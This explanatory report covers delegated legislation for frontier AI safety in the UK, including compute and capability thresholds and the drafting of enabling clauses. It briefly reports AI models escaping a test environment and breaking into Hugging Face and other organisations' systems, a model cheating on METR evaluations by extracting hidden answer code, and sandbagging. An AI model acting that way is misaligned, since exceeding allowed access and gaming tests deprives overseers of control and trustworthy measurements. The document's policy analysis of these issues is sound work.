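# Delegating technical AI safety standards to expert regulators under parliamentary control

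## Delegated legislation and why frontier AI raises the question

Delegated legislation is law that a minister, regulator or other body makes under a power given by an Act of the legislature. Lawyers also call it secondary or subordinate legislation. The Act that gives the power is the enabling Act (often "parent Act" in British documents), and each piece of law made under it is an instrument. The arrangement is old and common. According to *Delegated Legislation*, a guide from the Hansard Society, which studies the Westminster Parliament, delegated legislation makes up most of the general public law of the United Kingdom. Australia, New Zealand, the European Union and the United States have their own versions, with different names and checks.

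Delegated legislation has entered the debate over the safety of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Lawmakers in several countries want to require developers to test these models and hold back the dangerous ones. Someone has to decide which models such a law covers and what counts as failing a test. The answers are likely to be numbers that may need changing within a year and that few members of any parliament could work out themselves. This has led to the proposal that a minister, an expert regulator or a board should set them, and to concern about how much the elected chamber would still control.

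### From an Act to a duty on a developer

Suppose that Parliament passes an AI safety Act with two main sections. One forbids developers to release a "covered model" until it has passed the "required tests". The other allows the Secretary of State to define both phrases by regulations. When the Act becomes law, developers have no duties under it because no model is yet covered. The minister then makes regulations that set a threshold for coverage and list the tests, and lays them before Parliament under the procedure the Act prescribes. Once the regulations are in force, every developer whose model reaches the threshold must run the tests or face the penalties set out in the Act. If the threshold works badly, the minister can replace it with new regulations, changing which firms the Act applies to without amending the Act itself.

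The enabling Act specifies who may make the instrument, what it may cover and what steps must come first, and the courts can review whether the minister kept to those terms. Even sensible regulations on chatbot advertising could be challenged in court if they were made under this imaginary Act.

Britain has no such Act. In July 2024 the government said in the King's Speech, which sets out its programme of bills, that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. Neither a bill nor a consultation had followed by March 2026, as Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* complained. In November *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still found no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI.

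Regulations and orders bind everyone who fits their description. A statutory code is usually weaker. An Act requires a body to write the code and sets the code's legal weight. Under Britain's Highway Code, for example, a driver who ignores the code's advice commits no offence by that alone, but a court may count it against the driver. A code on testing AI models could work similarly, so that a developer that skipped a recommended test would have to show that it had met its duty by other means. Guidance is weaker still. It explains how a department or regulator interprets the law and what it would like firms to do, and it normally creates no duty of its own. A decision about one firm makes no general rule. The regulator applies existing rules to a named developer and orders it, for instance, to suspend a particular model. The firm can challenge the decision in court, but Parliament does not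 vote on it.

The same threshold can be set in any of these places, and Parliament's control over it varies accordingly. If the minister puts it in regulations, members usually have some chance to reject it. If officials put it in guidance, members may never see it. The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, which examines the powers that bills give ministers, criticised "disguised legislation" in *Democracy Denied?* (2021). It meant ministers using guidance, determinations and protocols in place of law, often with no parliamentary scrutiny. Current AI proposals would combine several of these forms. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), asked for a new regulator, which would set codes of practice, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade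 Committee wants a regulator with power to pause training and prohibit deployment, as the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports. A regulator would normally use that power against one firm at a time.

### Why legislatures delegate, and what they give up

The usual reasons for delegating are technical detail, speed and the shortage of legislative time. The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee is wary of wide ministerial powers but accepts that delegation is necessary. It quotes its own first report, from 1993, which argued that Parliament could not scrutinise all the detail in instruments if it were put into Acts, and that passing a new Act for every change of detail would be an impossible burden. In 1932 the Donoughmore Committee, an official inquiry into ministers' powers, also found definite advantages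 in delegation.

For AI, the need for repeated change seems a better reason to delegate than speed alone. The Lords committee rejected the claim that Parliament cannot legislate quickly, citing Brexit and the pandemic, and it has a good case where a single emergency is concerned. But a technical threshold has to be revised repeatedly. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed in June 2026 that legislators should review its suggested criteria for coverage at least once a year. Parliament could conceivably pass an AI bill every year, as it nearly always does with a Finance Act. But the bill would have to compete for time with every other bill in the session, and a test that researchers had discredited in the autumn might stay in law until the following summer.

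The standard objection is that delegation saves time by reducing parliamentary scrutiny. In each House, a bill goes through a general debate, line-by-line scrutiny in committee and a further stage for amendments. It then passes back and forth until the two Houses agree on the text. An instrument gets at most one debate in each House, and some get none. With very few exceptions, neither House can amend an instrument, so members have to accept or reject it whole. They hardly ever reject one, and the Institute for Government's *Secondary legislation* dates the last Commons vote against an instrument to 1979. An MP might agree that there should be a threshold but think the minister's figure is twice as high as it should be. She could propose another figure during the passage of a bill, but with regulations she can either vote for a figure she believes is wrong or vote against having the regulations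 at all.

There is also a constitutional complaint, because delegation moves the power to make law from Parliament to the executive. An enabling Act can offset this by limiting the power and requiring parliamentary oversight, but a government with a Commons majority can usually resist tight limits, as the Lords committee observed. The committee holds that the main aspects of policy belong in the bill and that only detailed implementation should be left to instruments. It therefore dislikes skeleton bills, which leave most of their policy for ministers to make later, and is suspicious of Henry VIII powers, which let ministers amend Acts. The committee's principle is easy to apply to the layout of a form but harder to apply to an AI threshold. The threshold looks like a detail because it is one figure in a schedule, yet it determines whether any developer has a duty at all.

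### Frontier models and the need for a line

A frontier model is a type of foundation model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights describes a foundation model as one that is trained on a large amount of data, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems. AI agents are programs that make decisions and act, alone or together, to reach objectives set for them.

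This generality makes the law hard to target. A legislature can regulate a medicine or an aircraft by naming the product and its use. But a general-purpose model has no single use, and AI as a whole ranges from email spam filters to tools for scientific discovery, to use the human rights committee's examples. Requiring developers to commission months of safety testing would be pointless for spam filters and would ruin many of the people who make them. So the law needs to specify which models or developers it covers.

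Current proposals draw that line differently. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 combines a compute threshold with financial conditions. It would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and either has over $500 million in AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. OpenAI prefers a capability threshold, which depends on what models can do, and wants the rules to apply only to the handful of companies building the most powerful models, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*.

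Alex Sobel, the MP who chairs the human rights committee, proposed a definition with no numerical threshold. His private member's bill of September 2026 would ban systems that can seriously damage national security through their capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities, as quoted by Mondaq. A developer can estimate the number of operations in a training run before it starts, but nobody can tell from Sobel's definition alone whether a given model is covered. Somebody would have to devise a test, and the test would include a numerical threshold, which the drafter had kept out of the bill.

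The line also decides who bears the cost. NDTV reports that critics close to the White House suspect the big AI companies of wanting rules that would entrench their lead and raise costs for smaller rivals. This criticism is not very convincing for the line that Anthropic proposes, because small firms would fall outside it. It would be stronger if someone later lowered the line, which a minister could do without a new Act if the delegated power were broad enough.

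The matter became pressing in the second half of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* puts the number of agents in the attack at 700. It also reports that Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had got into the systems of three organisations, which Anthropic attributed to a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner over internet access. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case and OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI Bill on 14 September, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for new safety legislation on 18 November. On 30 November the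 Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the world was approaching a "tipping point", according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. That day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed rules for the United States, including a power to block the training or deployment of models whose capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report.

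### Choosing a risk and choosing a measurement

The incidents strengthened the case for having some rule, but they did not settle at what level of capability it should begin or who should decide that level. On who should decide, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed a division of labour, which the Society for Computers & Law summarises. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would determine what risks society should accept. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models with the voluntary cooperation of developers and has no regulatory powers, would supply technical evidence. A separate regulator would enforce the resulting requirements. This scheme involves two decisions that are easy to confuse.

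One question is how much risk society accepts. A legislature might decide that no company may offer a model that substantially helps an untrained person to make a biological weapon. Or it might tolerate a little such help because the same model speeds up medical research. The choice is a judgement about what people should have to bear and for what benefit. No experiment can settle it, and elected legislatures make such judgements all the time.

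The other decision is which measurement shows that a model exceeds the accepted risk. An evaluator could test the model with written virology questions, or give novices access to it and see how far they get with a harmless laboratory task. A legislator could also skip testing and treat the amount of training compute as a sign of danger. These methods may well pick out different models, and each needs a cut-off. The choice may not be purely technical, even though it seems like work for specialists, because nobody yet knows which result marks the point where the danger begins. Whoever sets the cut-off must therefore choose whether to risk letting a dangerous model through or holding a harmless one back, which is again a choice about how much risk society accepts.

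For now, developers largely make both decisions themselves. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the Commons committee heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge whether their own systems meet them. The committee thought that firms, the public and Parliament were entitled to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and what right there is to challenge them. AISI may address the measurements before any legislature does. IBTimes UK expects it to publish proposed international technical standards for discussion among the G20 countries, although the institute describes itself as "highly uncertain" about the pace of AI progress.

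Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued for setting standards despite such uncertainty. He called the key risks of AI "poorly understood and speculative" and thought a mature science of them could easily take decades. He advised policymakers to encourage companies to publish early practices and keep revising them, rather than wait for that science or impose detailed regulations now. He accepted that such practices would often be under-explained and under-justified. His examples were companies' voluntary commitments, which bind nobody else. Applied to law, his advice favours delegation, because a minister can replace an instrument far more easily than Parliament can amend an Act. It also strengthens the objection to delegation, because members would be voting on a figure that they could not amend and that its makers could not fully justify.

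## Technical thresholds for AI models and why they go out of date

A technical threshold consists of a quantity to measure and a value at which legal duties begin. For frontier AI, legislators have mostly chosen to measure training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on models above 10^26 FLOP until President Trump revoked it.

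### Working out a model's training compute

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training it processes text in small pieces, called tokens, and predicts each next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the error smaller. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out the adjustment. Hence the usual estimate:

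training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps a database of AI models, lists the same figure. The model is well above a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but Meta would have needed about 2.6 times as much compute to reach 10^26.

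Someone who knows the hardware can also estimate training compute from that. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that speed, a developer would need some 53,000 of these chips for a week to reach 10^25 FLOP, or about 4,400 for twelve weeks. In practice it would need more, because chips seldom run at their rated speed.

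Both methods depend on facts that developers often keep to themselves. Where Epoch AI lacks them, it infers the compute from a model's scores on standard tests. When it checked this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The true figure for Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, is 7.9 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. A regulator with power to demand the developer's records could avoid such guesses, but it would still need a rule for what to count, since there is no standard method. Heim and Koessler think the details hardly matter while the compute in large training runs grows about fourfold a year. That is fair if the aim is to pick out a generation of models, but the details do matter to a developer whose model comes out at 9 × 10^24 by one method and 1.1 × 10^25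 by another.

### How a fixed line ages

Researchers keep finding better model designs and training methods, so developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability. If efficiency improves by a factor g every year, capability that took C FLOP at the start takes C ÷ g^t after t years. Here is what happens to capability that took 10^25 FLOP when a legislature set its line there:

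| Years later | Efficiency improves 3-fold a year | Efficiency improves 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

After three years, then, a developer could build a model as capable as those that worried the legislature and stay far below the threshold. The computation would also be cheap. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, on an optimistic assumption about chip rental and excluding staff and experiments. At the same price per operation, 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP would cost about $260,000 and 4.6 × 10^22 about $32,000.

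The rate of improvement is uncertain. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts it on the order of 400% a year but cites no source. Taken literally, that is a fivefold yearly improvement, which would bring 10^25 down to 8 × 10^22 in three years. Estimates can also depend heavily on what is measured. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level chosen. Running costs also reflect cheaper chips, so they can't be used to estimate training efficiency. Heim and Koessler found only a few papers on training efficiency, and no agreement on which measure of performance to hold constant. A legislature could write an automatic yearly reduction into its Act, but the two rates in the table produce thresholds that differ by a factor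 of eight by the third year.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of the largest training run would be only a tenth of the largest run's size about seventeen months later. The largest run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the European threshold.

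The number of models above each threshold grows accordingly. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP and 22 more that it could not confidently place below that threshold. The newest models on its list date from about mid-2025, so the total must be higher now. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reports only two publicly available models above 10^26 FLOP in April 2025. It forecasts 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028 (90% confidence interval 45 to 148) and 165 above 10^25 (103 to 306).

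Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP of training compute by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 figure ranges from about 10 to about 80, depending on investment and how many companies compete at the frontier. The projections include only "notable" models, such as those highly cited or state of the art, and count a base model and its later variants once. A regulator that treated every variant as a separate model would have more models to review.

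So a fixed compute threshold soon becomes too high to cover efficient new models with the capabilities that first caused concern, and too low to single out the few frontier models. Correcting either problem makes the other worse. If a regulator lowered the threshold to keep up with efficiency gains, it would quickly have more models to oversee than it could handle. In May 2025, Epoch AI already knew of at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP.

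### Compute spent after pre-training

The formula above describes pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers then improve the model through fine-tuning, which trains it further on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. A model can also use more compute when it is running. "Reasoning" models work through a problem in long intermediate text before they answer, and their answers tend to improve with more of this run-time compute.

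Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the compute used in pre-training. They found that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and that measuring every fine-tuned version again would be a heavy burden. They recognized that improvements made after pre-training could be equivalent to a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute, but they did not expect these to advance a model by several generations. They suggested that a regulator could allow for future improvements by setting the threshold about ten times lower.

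Ball argues that thresholds designed before reasoning models existed would have missed some of these models, even though they were plainly at the frontier. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and run-time compute have become relatively more important.

A legislature can deal with part of the problem by counting reinforcement learning as training. The preamble to the EU's AI Act already refers to cumulative compute, including methods that enhance a model before release. Run-time compute is harder to cover because it is used after training, and the customer often decides how much to buy. A developer could therefore report the same training figure for a model that answers at once and for one that works on each question for an hour. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI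 Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubts that the Act's wording can capture the source of these models' capabilities unless regulators stretch its meaning quite far.

Caputo also raises the possibility that pre-training is nearing its limit. He cites an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens for the world's whole stock of text, when leading models already used around 15 trillion. If developers cannot keep scaling up pre-training, they will look for other ways to make progress, and there may be many more companies at the frontier, each with its own methods. He acknowledges that experts disagree about whether this limit is close, but his point about regulation does not depend on the answer. A compute threshold becomes less useful as soon as a substantial share of progress comes from things it does not count.

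### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler concede most of these criticisms. More training compute tends to mean fewer errors in prediction, fewer errors tend to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean greater risk. Because each link is imperfect, they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They still defend it for the limited purpose of identifying models that deserve a closer look.

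Training compute has several advantages as a first filter. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so a developer can estimate the compute before training starts, and a regulator can require precautions during training, such as protection against theft of the model. The calculation costs very little, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model or the data. Developers can't easily evade the threshold by using less compute, because with any given training method this produces a weaker model. A high threshold also exempts small firms, which can't afford that much compute. Under Heim and Koessler's scheme, a developer above the threshold would notify the regulator and test the model. The test results, rather than the amount of compute, would determine what safeguards the model needed, and a developer whose model proved harmless could drop the precautions.

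*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested after vetoing an AI safety bill, reaches the same conclusion in more measured terms. Its chapter on "scoping", or whom a law should cover, advises against using compute alone and says that, if legislators use it at all, it may work best as a first filter. It points out that models for different media need vastly different amounts of compute, and that compute doesn't measure how widely people use a model. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another, also makes it harder to decide how much compute to attribute to a model.

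The filter argument deals much better with false alarms than with misses. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold pays for some tests and is then released from the heavier duties. But nobody has to test a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, so the more accurate second stage never happens. This kind of error becomes more likely every year as efficiency improves.

Heim and Koessler think it is unclear whether regulators should raise or lower the threshold over time. Gains in efficiency are a reason to lower it. But regulators set these thresholds as a precaution, when they do not know which models are dangerous, so the threshold should rise if experience shows that models just above it are harmless. It might also rise if society becomes better at defending itself, for example if AI helps the defenders of computer systems more than the attackers. Cheaper chips bring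 smaller firms above the threshold without changing what a model of a given size can do. A regulator may want to raise the threshold to spare those firms, but Heim and Koessler warn that this would mean accepting a higher level of risk for society. They recommend reviewing the threshold at least every couple of months, far more often than the annual review by legislators that Anthropic has proposed.

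Alternatively, a law could set a threshold that moves automatically, covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run to date. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that such a rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 models in the coming years, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. That steadiness would be convenient for the regulator, but a model would leave the scope of the law as soon as a rival trained one with more than ten times as much compute, even though the first model was no less dangerous than before. Heim and Koessler would let regulators adjust even a threshold that moves automatically.

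They also considered "effective compute" but advised regulators not to use it for now. It adjusts the raw figure for gains in efficiency, so it would seem to solve the problem in the table above. But calculating it requires choosing a performance test, and outsiders have trouble checking the result. A regulator that needs such a test might as well assess the model's capabilities directly.

### What a capability test measures

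A capability threshold is closer to what worries legislators, but a test score describes a model in a particular set-up. Testers choose the tasks, the wording of the instructions, how much time or money the model may spend, and what counts as success. They also need a harness, the software that passes tasks to the model, carries out its actions and determines what it can remember from one step to the next. Two evaluations from 2026 show how much these choices can change the result.

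In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR calculates this by giving the model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. Task length is the time a human would need; eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that it does not measure how long the model runs.

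GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. That interval was so wide because METR then had no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

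Suppose a regulation applied to models with a time horizon above 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual scoring and covered under either alternative, and even under the usual scoring, 24 hours is well within the margin of error. It is also unclear which scoring rule a regulator should prefer. Breaking into the answer file is not evidence that a model can do the programming task, but it demonstrates a skill that a regulator concerned about hacking would want to know about.

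METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That is sensible expert practice, but a developer could hardly predict such a judgement from a number in a regulation. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. According to METR, OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but METR warned readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

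The second case, which involved no cheating, concerns ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that the ARC Prize organisation uses to test AI models. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, in ARC Prize's Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it selects. It scored 99.9%, at a cost of $19,000, in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the model still scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none.

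Both scores are genuine. Running every developer's model in the same standard harness makes the comparison between them fair, but a regulator that wanted to know what customers could achieve with Astra might learn more from its score with the adapter. Comparing one model's adapter score with another's standard score would seriously mislead the regulator. Some news reports made this mistake when they compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness.

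Developers know how much the set-up matters. In July, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) for a harness that retains reasoning and condenses long conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol did far better in it than in the official harness. OpenAI wanted a high score because the benchmark is a contest, but if a law attached expensive duties to high scores, a developer would have reason to argue for the harness that gave lower ones. Heim and Koessler note that companies might also choose favourable tests or have their models underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A low score is weak evidence of safety in any case, because the testers may have failed to draw out what the model can do.

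Testers also can't measure a model's capabilities until there is a model to test, so a rule meant to protect the model from theft during training cannot depend on its final score. Bommasani and colleagues call this the problem of determination time. They consider thresholds based on risk evaluations promising, but say it is still an open question which evaluations are trustworthy enough. They look to government institutes' testing and companies' own safety frameworks for guidance.

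### Thresholds for developers

A law can also set thresholds for companies, as laws in other fields routinely do. In the United States, for instance, businesses with at most ten employees are partly exempt from keeping records of work injuries. Bommasani and colleagues advise against using such general measures of size for AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by headcount, and DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, has developed highly influential models. A threshold based on total size could miss firms like these and cover a huge manufacturer that was only trying out AI.

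Measures specific to AI, such as the revenue and research-spending conditions in Anthropic's framework, avoid the second mistake. Because 10^25 FLOP now costs so little, it is mainly these conditions that keep small firms out of that framework. However, a laboratory with little revenue and a modest budget could train a very capable model and have no duties under the law. Brundage and colleagues accept that any threshold will cover some companies needlessly and miss others that should be covered. One remedy they mention is to let technically knowledgeable regulators grant exemptions quickly, but this helps only the companies covered needlessly.

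Legislators could count users instead. The EU already does this for online platforms, where heavier duties begin at 45 million monthly users. This makes sense if the worry is that many people depend on one model. But the number is known only after release, and a developer that lets anyone download its model may never know it. The number of users is also irrelevant to the risk that a few people could misuse a model to make a weapon. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a measure that fits the purpose of the law.

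Ball goes further and argues that the law should regulate frontier firms instead of frontier models. Developers already update their models almost weekly, he says, and researchers are working on models that learn continuously, so it may become hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. A company is more stable, and duties on it could cover all its models, including those it uses only internally, as well as its research practices and security. This deals well with the problem of reasoning models, because a regulator would not need to find out how much compute went into each one.

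Regulating companies rather than models still requires thresholds, since the law must say which companies count as frontier firms. A threshold based on research spending might last longer than one based on FLOP, because a company cannot shrink its research budget by finding a better algorithm for one model. But better algorithms can also let another company do the same work for less and stay below the threshold. And if a covered company publishes a model for anyone to download, the company's duties do not automatically pass to the people who modify and run it.

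Bommasani and colleagues conclude that policymakers need a way to change the measure as well as the number attached to it. If an enabling Act only lets a minister replace "10^25" with another figure, the minister can keep a compute threshold up to date but cannot switch to test scores or research spending when compute stops being a useful guide.

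## What the Act decides and what it delegates

An Act delegates the power to set a threshold through an enabling clause, which may be less than a page long. The clause's wording determines how freely a minister can change the figure and whether they can also replace compute with a better measure. The following clause is an illustration and does not come from any bill.

> *Illustration: power to define covered models*
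>
> (1) The Secretary of State must by regulations set a threshold above which an AI model is a covered model.
>
> (2) The Secretary of State may use this power only to identify models that could cause, or help someone to cause, mass casualties or grave disruption of essential services.
>
> (3) The regulations may base the threshold on training compute, on results in a specified test, on the developer's spending on AI research, or on a combination of these, and must state how to measure each.
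>
> (4) The Secretary of State must have regard to evidence of what models on either side of the threshold can do, to the harm an uncovered model might cause, and to the cost to developers.
>
> (5) Before making the regulations, the Secretary of State must publish the advice of the AI Security Institute, consult developers and others the regulations are likely to affect, and publish reasons for the threshold.
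>
> (6) A threshold based on training compute must lie between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP.
>
> (7) The Secretary of State may not make the regulations until each House of Parliament has approved a draft.
>
> (8) The regulations expire two years after they come into force.

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill contains real powers to compare with these. The government introduced it in November 2025 to update the 2018 rules that protect the computer systems behind essential services. The science department of the time (DSIT) had to justify each power to a Lords committee, and its *Memorandum from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* gives the reasons.

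### The parts of an enabling clause

Because subsection (1) uses "must", the minister has a duty to set a threshold. If it used "may", a minister who disliked the Act could never make the regulations, and no developer would have any duties. The minister's duty still has no effect until the section is in force, and governments usually control when that happens. Clause 60 of the cyber bill, for example, lets the minister decide when most of the bill takes effect.

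Subsection (2) limits the purposes for which a minister can use the power. Without it, a minister might lower the threshold to burden a foreign competitor, or to cover models that give bad medical advice. The second might be a good idea, but Parliament would not have agreed to it. Courts can infer a purpose when an Act does not state one. In *Padfield*, a 1968 case about milk prices, the House of Lords held that a minister must use a power to promote the aims of the Act that gives it. But an inferred purpose is easier to dispute than a stated one. Clause 29(1), the main power in the cyber bill, states its purpose rather loosely. It covers regulations "for the purposes of, or in connection with" managing risks to network and information systems.

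British Acts usually give powers to "the Secretary of State" without naming a department, because governments create and abolish departments. Pinsent Masons reported that the new Prime Minister dissolved the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2026, moving AI to the Cabinet Office and cyber security to the culture department. Either could plausibly have been responsible for a threshold for an AI model's hacking ability.

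It matters more whether the minister can pass the power on. Suppose the regulations set the threshold at whatever figure AISI had most recently published. AISI could then change the law without consultation or a vote. Lawyers call this sub-delegation. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Legislative standards of the Constitution Committee* (2025), a compilation of the standards it had applied since 2017, would allow sub-delegation only in "very specific and limited circumstances". The cyber bill permits something close to it, since the minister's regulations may let a regulator designate the firms they bind.

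Subsection (3) lets the minister change the measure as well as the number. Without it, he could choose any measure that served the purpose, including one that Parliament had never considered. The requirement to state the method of measurement prevents a developer near the threshold from counting its FLOP in whichever way keeps it below.

An AI Act could also let a regulator name individual models below the compute threshold. An amendment to the cyber bill proposes something similar for data centres. The bill covers data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner. The amendment, proposed by Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns for online safety, is listed in the House of Lords' *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). It would also cover a smaller data centre if Ofcom, the communications regulator, thought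 that an incident there was likely to have a significant impact on the economy or daily life. A similar power over AI models would cover some of the efficient models that a fixed threshold misses, but their developers could no longer work out from the regulations whether they were covered.

Subsection (4) is a weak control, because a minister who considers the evidence and then sets a threshold that most experts think is too high has still complied. The cyber bill puts a stricter condition on the power to add new "essential activities". The minister may add an activity only if it is essential to the economy or to the day-to-day functioning of society, and a court can quash the regulations if it isn't. An AI Act could, for example, require evidence that models above the threshold can seriously help someone to make a weapon. But this could prevent the minister from acting as a precaution, and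 compute thresholds are designed to be precautionary. While the science is unsettled, a duty to consider the evidence is probably as much as a drafter can safely demand.

Consultation gives developers a chance to point out mistakes, such as a test that measures the harness more than the model. The cyber bill requires the minister to consult "such persons as the Secretary of State considers appropriate", so the minister who sets the policy also chooses who comments on it. Subsection (5) leaves the minister less discretion over whom to consult, and it also requires the advice and reasons to be published. Publication matters because members of Parliament cannot amend the figure and would otherwise have to vote on it without an explanation. Consultation also takes time. In its standards on preparing bills, the Constitution Committee treats six weeks as the minimum feasible consultation. If ministers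 followed the same practice for thresholds and reviewed them every couple of months, as Heim and Koessler recommend, they would be consulting almost continuously.

The upper limit in subsection (6) stops a minister from repealing the Act in practice by setting the threshold above every existing model, and the lower limit stops him from extending the Act's duties to university laboratories. But fixed limits go out of date just as fixed thresholds do. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, capability that took 10^25 FLOP at the start will take less than the lower limit of 10^24 early in the third year, and the minister will be unable to lower the threshold to match. At a sixfold rate, this happens in the second year. The minister could avoid both limits by switching to a threshold based on test results, because subsection (6) applies only to compute. Parliament would struggle to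 set limits for a test that nobody has devised. The cyber bill limits a quantity that goes out of date more slowly. Regulations may raise the maximum fine for a business, but never above £17 million or 10% of its annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Subsection (7) applies the affirmative procedure, so Parliament must vote to approve the regulations. DSIT chose the same procedure for new essential activities, reasoning that regulation would directly affect the businesses concerned. For the main power in clause 29(1), it chose the affirmative procedure only in listed cases and the negative procedure for the rest. Each Act sets the procedure for its own instruments, and if it names none, Parliament gets no vote. Subsection (8) forces the government to come back to Parliament by a deadline. Without it, an obsolete threshold would remain law until a minister chose to replace it, but if the government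 missed the deadline, no model would be covered.

### Skeleton bills and Henry VIII powers

An Act that consisted of this clause and similar ones for the tests, the penalties and the regulator would be a skeleton. Parliament would have agreed that there should be a law about dangerous AI models but left ministers to decide most of its content. EU law forbids the legislature to delegate the essential elements of a measure, and American courts also set limits on delegation. The UK Parliament has no such legal limit. Restraint comes instead from two Lords committees that report on bills, the Constitution Committee and the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, but a government can ignore them if it has the votes.

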